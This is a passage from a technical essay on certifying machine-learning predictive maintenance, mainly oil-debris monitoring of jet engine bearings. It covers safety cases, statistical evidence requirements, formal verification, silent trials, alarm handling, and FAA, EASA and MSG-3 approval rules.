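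When a failure cost 100 times as much as a planned replacement, the best threshold for the network was 0.85. Raising it to 0.90 let two of the 80 training engines fail, which more than tripled the average cost per replacement. A threshold tuned this closely to one set of engines could easily be too high for another.

Other studies compare predictive planning with older strategies. de Pater and Mitici (2021) planned repairs of aircraft cooling units with a limited stock of spares. Their method cost 48 percent less than waiting for failures and 30 percent less than preventive maintenance. Mitici and colleagues' method for planning engine maintenance cost 53 percent less than replacement at fixed times. These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies differ in equipment, assumed costs and the older strategies used for comparison. The savings also depend on how well the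 older strategy was chosen, since almost any predictor would look good against a badly chosen fixed interval.

A prediction can also trigger an inspection instead of a replacement. *An Alert-Assisted Inspection Policy for a Production Process with Imperfect Condition Signals* (2022) describes a policy that keeps age-based inspections and adds others when a model raises an alert. In the paper's numerical experiments, the policy cut expected costs by up to 44 percent when the model was accurate enough. A false alarm leads only to an extra inspection, and the scheduled inspections can still catch faults that the model misses.

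### Why injury needs its own limit

The metric of Kamariotis and colleagues measures the harm of a failure only in money. If the pump's failure could kill a worker, a company might try to account for this by raising the extra cost of failure to $10 million. With a standard deviation of 10 days, the best maintenance date would then move from day 33 to day 19, and the chance of the pump failing before maintenance would be about 1 in 43,000.

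Suppose another machine has the same predicted life and endangers a worker in the same way, but each day of its life is worth $10,000. The formula again gives day 33, with about a 1 in 300 chance of failure. This worker would face about 140 times the risk only because the machine costs more to replace, and the company would keep the savings.

Governments put a money value on small reductions in risk when they choose which safety measures to fund. A company can do the same for risks that are already acceptable, but it should first set a limit on the probability of a dangerous failure. The planner then rules out every maintenance date for which that probability would exceed the limit and chooses the cheapest of the remaining dates.

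If the limit is 1 in 100,000, the operator has to remove a pump with a standard deviation of 10 days by day 17. With a standard deviation of 20 days, the pump would exceed the limit within about an hour, so the operator would have to stop it immediately. Neither result is reliable, because both assume that the normal distribution is accurate for extremely rare early failures. A conformal bound would avoid that assumption, but at this level it would require data from about 100,000 pumps run to failure under the same conditions.

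## The evidence needed before a prediction can replace an inspection

Showing that a model meets a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 would take more run-to-failure records than any operator has. Whether the model has to meet such a limit by itself depends on what else would catch the faults it misses. A missed fault does no harm if technicians still inspect the machine exactly as they did before, but it can cause an accident if they have stopped inspecting because they trust the model.

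### Three roles for the same monitor

Rajamani (2025), in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, gives an example from jet engines. Technicians inspect the magnetic chip detectors in the oil every 100 engine flight hours. The manufacturer then adds a sensor that continuously estimates the amount of debris in the flowing oil and raises an alert when it exceeds a set limit. Because of this sensor, the manufacturer decides that inspections can be 500 hours apart. Engineers call permission for such a change a *maintenance credit*. An operator could also drop the inspections altogether.

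The monitor can therefore be extra advice, a reason to inspect less often or the only safeguard. The example includes no detection rates, so the rates below are invented. Suppose a damaged bearing sheds metal for 300 flight hours before it fails, each inspection has an 80 percent chance of finding the metal, and the monitor misses 10 percent of damaged bearings.

| Arrangement | Damaged bearings that nobody finds in time |
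|---|---:|
| Inspection every 100 hours, no monitor | 0.8% |
| Inspection every 100 hours plus monitor | 0.08% |
| The same, but with less careful inspections | 2.2% |
| Inspection every 500 hours plus monitor | 5.2% |
| Monitor only | 10% |

With inspections every 100 hours, three fall within the 300 hours, and the chance that all three miss the metal is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. With inspections every 500 hours, the chance that none falls within that period is 40 percent. Inspections alone would then miss 52 percent of damaged bearings (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), and the monitor misses a tenth of those.

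When the monitor only adds advice to existing inspections, a miss means the company doesn't get an early warning that it wouldn't have had without the monitor. After the change to 500 hours, 52 damaged bearings in every 1,000 go undetected instead of 8. The monitor is the same, so the extra 44 failures result from the decision to rely on it.

The third row shows how adding a monitor can do harm. Technicians who know that a sensor is watching the oil may only glance at the detectors. If each inspection then finds the metal 40 percent of the time instead of 80, more bearing faults go undetected than without the monitor. In this example, the monitor improves safety only if inspections still find the metal at least 57 percent of the time. An operator that adds a monitor "for information only" should therefore keep checking how well its inspectors perform.

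All these figures assume that the monitor and the inspectors miss different bearings. Both look for metal in the oil, so both could miss a crack that sheds almost none, like the one in the Norwegian Super Puma.

### How the monitor can fail

Rajamani divides a monitoring system into sensing, acquisition, transmission, analysis and action, with some of this work on the aircraft and some on the ground. A hazard analysis can go through the same stages and ask how each could leave a damaged bearing in service. For the oil-debris monitor, it might begin like this:

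| Stage | What goes wrong | Consequence | Independent safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The sensor stops working | The debris count stays at zero and the engine looks healthy | A test signal before each flight |
| Sensing | The fault sheds little metal | No alert | Vibration monitoring |
| Acquisition | The counter resets when power drops | The total is too low | Comparison with the metal on the chip detectors at each inspection |
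| Transmission | A flight's data never reach the ground | Nobody sees the alert | A separate list of flights without data |
| Analysis | The debris is unlike anything in the training data | A late prediction | A fixed limit on the raw count, applied outside the model |
| Analysis | The model raises false alarms | Needless removals, and staff who trust alerts less | A chip detector inspection before anyone removes an engine |
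| Action | A technician dismisses a correct alert | The damaged bearing keeps flying | A second engineer examines the debris before anyone closes the alert |

The first four failures are dangerous because they make the equipment appear healthy. A debris count of zero can come from a healthy bearing or a disconnected sensor, so the system has to treat missing evidence as a fault. The helicopter that crashed in 2009 had produced 667 warnings that nobody saw.

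A safeguard is independent of the prediction only if no single cause can disable both. A program that checks whether the debris count is plausible would accept a zero from a dead sensor, but sending a test signal through the sensor would reveal the failure. The fixed limit on the raw count protects only against a bad model, because the limit and the model rely on the same sensor reading.

The last row matters as much as the others. If technicians act on 95 percent of correct alerts, one damaged bearing in 20 stays in service even if the model detects every one. The required detection rate must therefore apply to the whole process, from the sensor to the repair.

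### Building the safety argument

Engineers organize this reasoning into a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build one for a machine-learning component in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) presented the method in a reliability journal, in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied it to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the method requires.

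The argument starts with the hazard, here a bearing that breaks up in flight after the monitor failed to give a usable alert. The next step is to decide how much risk is tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for this limit: the performance of the existing system, established safety standards, and the judgment of experts and users. Suppose that one bearing becomes damaged per 100,000 engine flight hours, and that a standard tolerates one such failure in flight per 10 million hours. Then at most 1 percent of damaged bearings may go undetected. A company that wanted the new arrangement to be no worse than the old inspections would have to set the limit at 0.8 percent.

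The engineers can work out the required detection rate from this limit. With inspections every 500 hours, the inspectors alone miss 52 percent, so the monitor may miss at most 0.01/0.52, or 1.9 percent. The engineers also need a lead time. If an aircraft can spend 40 flight hours away from its base, and the data can take 10 more to reach an engineer, an alert has to come at least 50 hours before failure, and any later alert counts as a miss.

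Developers have to translate a safety requirement such as "keep the engine safe" into requirements on the model's output, because they can't train a network on it directly. Hawkins and colleagues divide these into performance and robustness requirements. A performance requirement for this model would be to raise an alert at least 50 hours before failure for 98.1 percent of damaged bearings. A robustness requirement would be to do so at every oil temperature found in service and with a fifth of the readings missing. Average accuracy is not enough, because some errors are more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that misreads a 40 mph sign, which is more dangerous if it reads 70 than if it reads 30. Similarly, predicting a failure too late is more dangerous than predicting it too early.

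These requirements hold only within an *operating domain*. For the oil-debris monitor, the engine model, bearing supplier, oil, filter, sensor version and type of flying would define that domain. A new filter that catches particles before they reach the sensor would take an otherwise unchanged engine outside it.

The data then have to match that domain. AMLAS lists four criteria for the data: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Debris records from a different sensor may not be relevant, and records without any winter flights are incomplete. The labels must be accurate too. Hawkins and colleagues cite an eye-disease model whose errors fell by 30 percent when three specialists settled their disagreements over the labels instead of taking a majority vote. Two workshops that disagree about what counts as a spall could harm a bearing model in the same way. As an example of imbalance,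 Hawkins and colleagues cite a kidney-failure model whose training patients were 93.6 percent male. A debris model could be similarly biased if nearly all the damaged bearings in its training data had spalled on the inner track.

AMLAS requires a verification dataset separate from the data that developers use to build and tune the model. The tests must also measure whether the model meets the stated requirement, so a low average error in remaining useful life (RUL) would not support a claim about alerts 50 hours before failure.

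AMLAS covers only the learned component, so sensors, data links and ground computers need their own safety evidence. Rajamani notes that many ground systems use ordinary commercial hardware and software, which makes it harder to show that they are safe. The learned component is also hard to check by reading its code. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that data mostly determine what such a component does, whereas conventional software follows written instructions. An engineer could therefore review every line of a network's code and still know little about which bearing faults it will miss.

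If the monitor stops working, the operator returns to inspections every 100 hours. The last part of the argument must show that the operator has the people and procedures to do this.

A safety case can be well organized and still wrong, so its writers should look for facts that would defeat it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides a template for these "defeaters". For the oil monitor, one defeater is that some bearings crack without shedding metal. The engineers must either show that this is rare enough or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on detecting metal. They also have to revise the case when the data or the model's performance changes, as *E-LENS* (2025) notes.

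### How many failures are enough

Suppose the monitor has caught every one of n damaged bearings. Its true miss rate p may still be above zero, because a monitor that misses a few percent can easily get through a short test without a miss. The chance of that is (1 − p)^n. The largest miss rate that remains plausible at the 95 percent level is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

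For small p, the solution is close to 3/n. If a monitor detects the faults in all 30 damaged bearings it is tested on, the test therefore shows only that its miss rate is below about 10 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent requires 299 damaged bearings without a miss, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If the monitor misses one bearing, the number required rises to 473.

The required number depends heavily on the monitor's role. The table uses the earlier assumptions and the same 1 percent limit on faulty bearings that go undetected.

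| Inspection interval | Share that inspections alone miss | Highest tolerable miss rate for the monitor | Damaged bearings needed, with no misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 hours | 0.8% | Any | 0 |
| 150 hours | 4% | 25% | 11 |
| 250 hours | 16.8% | 6.0% | 49 |
| 500 hours | 52% | 1.9% | 155 |
| No inspections | 100% | 1% | 299 |

An operator with 200 engines that each fly 3,000 hours a year would see about six damaged bearings a year. The operator would need about two years to justify a 150-hour inspection interval this way, 26 years to justify 500 hours, and 50 years to justify dropping the inspections. Ten similar operators could collect the data ten times as fast, but only if they used the same sensor, software and type of bearing.

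The cases must also be independent. Repeated alerts about one bearing count as one case, and 20 bearings from a single bad batch may fail so similarly that they provide little more information than one. A test in which every bearing failed on short flights is weak evidence about long ones.

Bearings removed before failure can count toward the total if a workshop confirms the damage. But if the operator opens only the engines that caused an alert, every damaged bearing it finds will be one that the monitor detected, and the miss rate will appear to be zero. Inspecting engines that caused no alert is the operator's main way of discovering missed faults before one causes a failure, so an operator that drops these inspections loses evidence as well as protection.

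### What rigs, simulators and physics can add

Few operators can wait for 155 damaged bearings, so most have to use other evidence. It helps to break the monitor's task into five steps. The damaged bearing has to shed metal, the metal has to reach the sensor, the sensor has to count it, the analysis has to raise an alert and somebody has to act on it. If each step works 99 percent of the time, all five work only about 95 percent of the time. To reach 98.1 percent overall, each step needs to work about 99.6 percent of the time.

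A test rig can provide very good evidence for some of these links. Engineers can release thousands of steel particles of known size into an oil circuit and count how many the sensor registers. They can also add gaps and noise to recorded debris counts and run them through the software repeatedly. The first link is the hardest to test, because a bearing damaged on purpose may not shed metal the way one does after years in service.

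Hawkins and colleagues accept simulated data where real samples are impossible to get, but say the simulator may need its own validation and approval. Henry and colleagues say only data from real engines could show whether their model's diagnoses are valid in operation.

Physics can establish limits that data can't. If oil can carry only particles below a certain size from the bearing to the sensor, no amount of training will make the monitor detect larger ones. An equation for crack growth can also predict how much warning there will be before a part under a given stress fails. These arguments are reliable only if their assumptions are correct. The Super Puma's certification, for example, relied on the plausible assumption that a fatigued bearing track would spall visibly before the gear broke.

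Redundancy seems to be the quickest way to reduce the amount of testing needed. Hawkins and colleagues agree that a backup without machine learning may lower the performance required of the learned component. If oil and vibration monitors each miss 10 percent of faults independently, both miss only 1 percent. Testers need 29 faults without a miss to show that one monitor misses less than 10 percent, and 299 to show that it misses less than 1 percent. Testing both monitors on the same 29 faults could therefore seem enough to show that together they miss less than 1 percent.

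Combining two monitors reduces the number of faults needed for testing only if their misses are independent. Suppose one monitor detects metal debris, the other detects vibration, and each misses 5 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 0.25 percent of the time. But if 2 percent of faults produce neither debris nor vibration, the combined miss rate is about 2.1 percent, more than eight times as high. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal these shared misses, and testing the two together still takes hundreds of faults because joint misses are rare.

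Engineers disagree about how far such evidence can replace field failures. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, describe an approach that builds confidence from agreement between different methods, such as tests and formal models. They add that systems that work in varied conditions may also need checks while they run. An engineer who favors substitution can argue that demanding 299 failures would keep useful monitors out of service while people continue to rely on inspections that also miss faults. A critic can answer that a rig, a simulator and an equation often share the same assumptions about how the part fails, so their agreement doesn't show that those assumptions are right.

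Much of the disagreement is about how much a rig test should count compared with a field failure. Suppose a monitor has caught all 200 faults on a rig. If each counts as a full field failure, the operator needs 99 more from service to reach the required 299. If each counts as a tenth of one, the operator still needs 279. No formula can set this weight. The best evidence for it would come from comparing the same kind of fault on the rig and in service, and a few well-documented field failures can make that possible long before there are 299.

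### What explanations and proofs establish

An explanation shows which readings led to a prediction. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) calls such explanations crucial because engineers must be able to check a recommendation before acting on it. They can also help engineers spot false alarms. If an alert about a bearing depends mainly on an oil temperature sensor that a mechanic replaced yesterday, an engineer has a good reason to check the sensor first.

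Explanations help much less with missed faults. A monitor that misses a damaged bearing raises no alert, so no one has a reason to read an explanation, which would only list readings that look normal anyway. Hawkins and colleagues would treat interpretability as a safety requirement only where it clearly affects safety. For the oil monitor, a developer could test whether it does by giving engineers correct and incorrect alerts, with and without explanations, and counting how many they judge correctly.

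An interpretable model goes further, because people can read the whole calculation. Henry and colleagues' engine model has 411 rules, one of which sets the predicted RUL to zero whenever the estimated damage on a shaft reaches its maximum. A reviewer can therefore be sure that the model will never report maximum shaft damage alongside a long RUL. But the rule applies to *estimated* damage, so it did not prevent the model's late predictions for fan faults.

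*Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a program has a stated property for every input in a certain range, instead of testing only some of them. Henry and colleagues built their model so that it should be possible to prove, for example, that more estimated damage never leads to a longer predicted life. They did not run a program to produce such proofs.

The aerospace company Collins has supplied three networks that estimate RUL for a yearly competition between verification programs. The networks have up to 262,000 parameters, and Collins defined three kinds of property for them:

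- *Robustness*: the prediction stays nearly the same when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40 percent.
- *Monotonicity*: the prediction moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5 to 20 percent.
- *If-then*: when certain readings lie within given ranges, the predicted life lies within an expected range.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), seven programs settled all 62 questions about whether these networks satisfied given properties, proving 45 of the properties and disproving 17 by finding inputs that violated them. Collins deliberately varied how demanding the questions were, so the 17 violations don't mean that the networks fail 27 percent of the time. Each violation gives developers a specific set of readings to examine.

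Each proof of robustness or monotonicity covers only readings close to one chosen set, so other readings need their own proofs. The proofs also don't compare the prediction with what happened to the part. A network that predicted 100 hours of remaining life for every bearing would be perfectly robust. It would fail a sensible if-then property, but engineers could write that property only if they already knew what life to expect from those readings.

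Verification programs can have bugs too. In the competition's main track, the organizers recorded 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-place program and one for the winner. Neither program made an error on the Collins networks. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check.

In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins tried formal methods on a model that estimates bearing life. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that the methods helped to check the model's stability, robustness and intended behavior but needed to scale to larger models. The 2026 competition shows progress on networks the size of the bearing model. Larger networks remain difficult. On six image classifiers chosen partly for their difficulty, the best program settled 38 of 60 questions.

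For the oil-debris monitor, a proof could rule out an absurd prediction, such as a longer remaining life when the debris count rises. This would remove one row from the hazard analysis. Only evidence from real bearings can show that damaged bearings shed enough metal for the monitor to count.

### A silent trial, then small steps

Before relying on a monitor, the operator should run it in a *silent trial* beside the existing inspections. The monitor records its alerts, but the inspectors don't see them. If they did, they would inspect the engines with alerts more closely, and nobody could tell what each method would have found alone. A separate engineer should see the alerts and step in if an engine appears to be in danger.

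A year-long trial on the 200 engines would probably include about six damaged bearings. Even if the monitor caught all six, its true miss rate could be as high as 39 percent. The trial would be much better at measuring frequent events, such as false alarms, lost data and delays before alerts reach an engineer. It could therefore show that a monitor is not good enough, but not that the inspections are unnecessary.

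The operator can then rely on the monitor in steps. Under the earlier assumptions, the operator could move to inspections every 150 hours after the monitor has detected 11 damaged bearings without a miss, and every 250 hours after 49 without a miss. Applying each step to only some of the engines at first limits the harm from a mistake. If the operator chooses those engines at random, the rest form a fair comparison group.

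Missing data need a fixed rule, so that busy staff don't have to rely on judgment. One option is to start the 100-hour inspection clock at the last valid reading. If a sensor fails 30 hours after an inspection, the engine's next inspection would then be due 130 hours after the previous one, whatever was scheduled before. The worst option is to fill the gap with the last healthy value, because the data would keep showing a healthy engine after the sensor had failed.

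The monitor should also withhold its prediction when the readings are unlike its training data. Razzaq and Zhao propose measuring how closely a model's stated uncertainty follows the distance between new readings and the training data. They trained on four bearings from one public dataset and tested on bearings from two others. An operator can run a similar test with records from another engine type, checking whether the monitor flags them as unfamiliar. This safeguard won't catch a new fault whose readings look normal.

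*Drift* is a gradual change in the readings or in how they relate to damage. Engineers can watch for a change in the readings by tracking the average debris count of healthy engines each month. If the average drops by a third after a change of oil filter, the monitor may have become less sensitive, even though no engine looks worse. This check works within weeks because healthy engines provide plenty of data. Detecting a change in how debris relates to damage takes longer because it requires damaged parts.

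Rajamani calls records from dismantled parts the most direct way to check whether a monitoring system's analysis is correct. For each part, the workshop should record the damage it found, along with the monitor's version, the monitor's last prediction and any alerts. It should do the same for some parts that triggered no alert.

Developers will want to retrain the model on these records. Because data determine most of what the model does, a retrained model is a new model even if its code hasn't changed. It needs a new version number, a test on data that the developers have not used and another silent trial. It may catch more faults overall but miss some that the old version caught, so the testers should compare the two fault by fault. If a model updated itself in service, the evidence for the earlier version would go out of date without anyone having decided to change the model.

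### How staff respond to alarms

Any technician should be able to order an earlier inspection, whatever the model predicts. But to dismiss an alert, an engineer should have to examine the engine, record a physical finding and get a second engineer to agree.

This rule is necessary because false alarms give people good reason to doubt the next alarm. Henry and colleagues cite an estimate that about one fault signal in six on aircraft ends with no fault found. For rare failures, the share of false alarms can be far higher. Before the 2009 helicopter crash, experienced engineers investigated a correct warning and still dismissed it, though one accident can't show how often this happens.

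The opposite mistake is *automation bias*, in which people trust a machine over other evidence. For example, a technician who sees metal on a chip detector might dismiss it because the monitor shows no fault. Hawkins and colleagues want safety engineers to account for this bias wherever a person is supposed to catch the model's errors.

An operator can measure both problems. It can record how long alerts wait before someone looks at them and how many are closed without an inspection. It can also place test particles on some detectors and count how many the inspectors report, both before installing the monitor and a year later. If the share reported falls from 80 percent to 60 percent, the operator should recalculate the inspection interval using the lower figure.

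A threshold that produces fewer false alarms may win back the staff's trust, but it also makes the monitor miss more faults. A two-stage response is often better because false alarms then take up minutes instead of days. Staff take a quick look at the chip detectors when the reading crosses a low threshold, and remove the engine only if it crosses a high one or they find metal on the detectors.

### When to stop relying on the monitor

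Before lengthening any inspection interval, the operator should write down the conditions under which it will stop relying on the predictions. Once the savings have begun, people will find reasons to treat each problem as an exception. Suitable conditions include a confirmed missed fault, too many flights without data, a sudden change in the false alarm rate, and a new bearing supplier or oil.

Even one early miss is a serious sign that the monitor is worse than stated in the safety case. If the fleet has six damaged bearings a year, a monitor with a true miss rate of 1.9 percent has an 11 percent chance of missing at least one in the first year. At a true miss rate of 10 percent, the chance is 47 percent. After a miss, the operator should return to the old inspection interval at least until it knows why the monitor missed the fault and whether other engines could have the same problem.

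Returning to the shorter interval can be difficult. If the 200 engines are spread evenly across a 500-hour interval, about 160 of them will have gone more than 100 hours since their last inspection, and these will all become overdue at once when the operator withdraws the credit. The longer interval cut the fleet's workload from about 16 inspections a day to about three. A company that reduced its staff to match would take around seven weeks to clear the backlog, and in the meantime it would have to ground the overdue engines or fly them with a monitor it no longer trusts. The plan for the longer interval therefore has to include enough trained inspectors to return to the shorter one.

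## Approval rules and standards

Even with a strong safety case, an airline can't replace an approved inspection with a prediction until a regulator agrees. Aviation has the most explicit rules for this, although regulators and industry groups wrote them for monitoring systems in general and not for learned models. Factories have no single equivalent, and the rules that apply depend mainly on whether a model is part of a safety function, such as an automatic shutdown.

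### What the FAA expects from an airline

The main American document is the FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), usually known as AC 43-218. Its last update, in December 2025, made only editorial changes. It is guidance, not law, so an airline may propose another way of meeting the regulations. But to rely on monitoring, the airline needs an FAA authorization, numbered D302, and must give its FAA office at least 90 days' notice.

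The monitoring system also needs its own design approval. The FAA calls an approved system *certified for credit*, which means it may add to, replace or otherwise change an accepted maintenance practice. An airline needs no authorization to add its own tasks if they don't affect airworthiness, so a model that only advises engineers can go into service without these steps. Rajamani points out that most monitoring on today's airliners was introduced this way, because it saved money and had no effect on safety.

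The circular's most demanding use of monitoring is the *airworthiness determination*, in which the data are the only basis for deciding that a system is safe to fly. For example, a mechanic might confirm that a component works by reading its data instead of opening a panel and testing it. The person responsible for the decision must hold a mechanic's or repairman's certificate, so neither the software nor an uncertified analyst can make it.

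How strict the requirements are depends on the system being monitored. If its failure would be critical, every stage of the monitoring is also treated as critical, including data transmission and analysis, so even a model on an office computer can face demanding standards. The FAA automatically treats the failure as critical when the monitoring is used to meet a mandatory requirement, such as an airworthiness directive.

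The FAA wants the accuracy and integrity of ground equipment to match the rest of the chain. Most of this equipment is ordinary commercial hardware, so the company that holds the design approval may have to set a minimum performance standard for it. That company also decides how much data may be missing. The airline has to identify any loss of data as early as possible, and may have to send a technician to do the traditional task instead. The airline should also explain how it will alert staff when part of the chain stops working. In the 2009 Super Puma accident, staff received no such alert on the evening when 667 warnings failed to appear.

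Training has to cover everyone involved, from data analysts to mechanics. They need to know which aircraft have approved monitoring, when it counts for credit and what to do when data are missing. Mixed fleets are a particular risk, because mechanics may move a part from an aircraft with approved monitoring to one without it.

Monitoring cannot replace the inspection of *required inspection items*, which are maintenance jobs that could endanger the aircraft if done wrong. Even if sensor data show that a flight control moves normally, a second qualified person must check that the mechanic installed it correctly.

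The circular also says that operators without a formal program for tracking maintenance problems should have a way to report faults that a system was certified to find but missed, and faults that it reported but a workshop could not confirm. Other operators should connect monitoring to their existing tracking program. Evidence about missed faults and false alarms is scarce, and these records would help measure both.

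*Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the circular for naming the topics that a design holder must cover without specifying how to show that the system works. The criticism is fair because the circular gives no required detection rate and no method for measuring one. Two of the five researchers do work for Airbus and Delta, which would benefit from a clearer route to approval.

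### How monitoring enters a maintenance plan

The manufacturer of a new aircraft works with regulators, suppliers and other experts to choose the scheduled maintenance tasks. They use a method called MSG-3, which developed from the 1968 work on the Boeing 747. Each airline then builds its own maintenance program from the resulting report. An international group of regulators, the Maintenance Review Board Policy Board, approves changes to MSG-3 through numbered issue papers.

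EASA's *IMRBPB Issue Papers* lists the three papers that brought monitoring into the method for airplanes. Issue Paper 180, from April 2018, introduced it. Issue Paper 197, from May 2021, clarified which features of a monitoring system need approval from certification staff. Issue Paper 211, from May 2023, changed how maintenance planners judge whether monitoring is effective.

MSG-3 originally had two levels of analysis. At Level 1, a working group decides how serious each failure would be. At Level 2, it chooses a *classic* task, such as an inspection or a replacement, for each cause of that failure. The issue papers added Level 3, where the group asks whether monitoring could take the place of the classic task.

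The substitute can be an *alternative*, which replaces the classic task completely, or a *hybrid*, which combines monitoring with some of the traditional work. In Rajamani's oil-debris example, dropping the chip detector inspections would be an alternative, and doing them every 500 hours instead of every 100 would be a hybrid.

A hybrid is not always worth having. For example, if technicians open a valve every 1,000 hours to look for a worn seal, corrosion and a weak spring, a new sensor that detects only the worn seal saves almost no work, because they still have to open the valve just as often to look for the other two. According to the minutes in IMRBPB (2023), Boeing argued that the old logic could lead a working group to choose such a hybrid. Issue Paper 211 therefore moved the effectiveness check to the end, when the group knows whether it is judging an alternative or a hybrid.

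The helicopter industry's representative told the Policy Board in 2023 that Level 3 excludes MSG-3 category 5, which covers safety-related failures that the crew would notice, and category 8, which covers hidden safety-related failures. The minutes record no objection. Henry and colleagues likewise describe credit under these issue papers as limited to non-safety tasks. EASA's index, which runs to May 2026, lists no later title suggesting that the Board has lifted this limit.

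Rajamani does not mention this limit. His oil-debris monitor could replace an inspection through Level 3 only if the working group had decided that the bearing's failure would not affect safety. AC 43-218 has no such general ban, since the FAA allows for monitoring that meets mandatory safety requirements and treats such monitoring as critical.

The limit matters most for helicopters. The helicopter industry's representative told the Board that most monitored helicopter components fall into categories 5 and 8, so the industry had little interest in Level 3. Another paper, from 2017, covered credit for helicopter monitoring, but by May 2023 nobody had applied it with a system certified for credit. Meissner and colleagues add that American and European guidance on helicopter monitoring excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Under that guidance, operators could not have received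 credit for vibration monitoring of the planet gears that broke in the two Super Puma accidents.

Airplane manufacturers have made more progress. According to the minutes in IMRBPB (2025), Boeing reported that regulators had approved maintenance reports that include health monitoring, but Boeing considered it too early to assess how well the monitoring worked. Airbus expected its first applications by the end of 2025 and still described the work as a trial. Regulators have therefore approved health monitoring before there is much evidence of how well it works in service, at least for tasks that don't affect safety.

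The industry also disagrees about what approval ground computers need. At the 2023 meeting, a Delta representative said that ground equipment in current use does not necessarily need approval. An American Airlines representative thought that data collected on the ground for maintenance probably did not need the same level of assurance. Another participant suggested that the requirements could depend on how critical the task is, the view closest to the FAA's position. The dispute affects learned models because many run on ground computers.

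### SAE's checklist

Level 3 compares monitoring with a classic task, so it doesn't suit an engine that has had a monitor from the start and never had a traditional inspection. SAE International, an engineering standards organization, published the recommended practice ARP7122 in May 2025, partly to address such cases. Its term *airworthiness credit* covers monitoring that has no older task to replace.

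According to Rajamani, who worked on such standards, ARP7122 reduces the design problem to nine questions. One covers the applicant's justification for using health monitoring, six cover the design and what happens if the monitoring fails, and two cover documentation, maintenance and continued validation. For detailed requirements, the applicant has to consult older standards, such as the aviation industry's rules for developing onboard software.

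SAE International leaves the applicant and the regulator to agree on how critical the function is, what safeguards it needs, and how much mitigation and evidence are enough. This flexibility is sensible for a document that covers everything from cabin equipment to engines, but two applicants with similar monitors could face different demands.

Setting a tolerable miss rate is harder for a new design. An applicant who replaces an existing inspection can at least aim to miss no more faults than the inspectors did. A new design has no earlier inspection to serve as a baseline, so the regulator has to set the rate in some other way.

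Meissner and colleagues reviewed a draft of ARP7122 and its predecessor for engines. Both documents included a comparison between the automated system and human inspectors, but neither explained how to measure the system's performance. Regulators have already accepted structural monitoring for Wi-Fi antenna installations and for the aft pressure bulkhead of the Boeing 737, but the companies have not disclosed the technical details, so other applicants can't copy the method.

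### What these rules leave open for learned models

AC 43-218 does not mention machine learning, and neither does any title in EASA's index of issue papers. An applicant can still seek approval for a learned model under the general rules, but those rules leave several of the model's problems unsolved.

The circular centers on *alert levels*, values set in advance to represent a certain amount of deterioration. An airline may act earlier than the approved level requires, for example by removing a brake with 5 percent of its wear left instead of 2 percent. This works because the percentage means the same thing before and after the change. However, a forecast of 100 hours of remaining life depends on the training data and on future use, so the same number can mean something different after developers retrain the model.

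The FAA wants a procedure for analyzing changes to the monitored fleet, but its circular does not specify how much testing a retrained model needs. The circular also does not cover unfamiliar data. An airline has to respond when readings are missing, but a new kind of fault can produce a complete set of readings that the model misinterprets.

These documents also don't specify how many detections an operator needs as evidence, or how far rig tests can make up for missing field evidence. Under the assumptions used earlier for the oil-debris monitor, an operator would need to see 155 damaged bearings detected without a miss before moving to 500-hour inspections.

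### The regulators' work on AI

EASA and the FAA are addressing these gaps separately from the maintenance rules. Henry and colleagues say the assurance rules for such analytics are still being written.

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on AI trustworthiness, for comment in November 2025. It is the more formal of EASA's two current documents. It proposes a general framework for assuring AI in aviation, including how people work with AI, and focuses on systems that learn from data. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the framework to particular fields of aviation. The notice creates no duties until EASA and the European Commission complete the rulemaking.

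The other document, a concept paper, gives more detailed technical guidance. Henry and colleagues list Issue 3 as a 2026 proposal, so it is not final either. They take three expectations from this emerging guidance: developers should define the operating domain and detect inputs outside it, identify where performance gets worse, and provide explanations that maintenance staff can use. The second matters for their own engine model, which predicts remaining life poorly for fan faults. An airline would need to know that before relying on the model.

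EASA also classifies AI by how much authority people keep. Meissner and colleagues summarize the levels as follows, and the maintenance examples are illustrations.

| EASA level | Role of the AI | Possible maintenance example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps collect and analyze information | Plots the debris count and marks unusual changes |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Recommends removing an engine within 50 hours |
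| 2A | Acts under a person's direction, and the person keeps full authority | Books the removal after an engineer approves it |
| 2B | Acts under supervision, and the person keeps partial authority | Reschedules inspections while an engineer watches |
| 3A | Acts alone, but a person can override some decisions when alerted | Releases aircraft unless it alerts an engineer |
| 3B | Acts alone, with no possibility of override | Releases aircraft without an engineer |

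A model at a low level can still be risky. A level 1B model only makes recommendations, but if the airline has stopped inspecting the part, an engineer who receives no recommendation has no reason to look at it.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan and contains no approval requirements. The FAA proposes to work step by step, starting with lower-risk uses, and rely on existing aviation safety methods where possible. It also distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which changes in service. Fixed models are easier to approve because the version in flight is the one engineers tested. A remaining-life model that developers retrain every few months falls between the two, unless the airline treats each version as a new product.

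### Safety functions in industry

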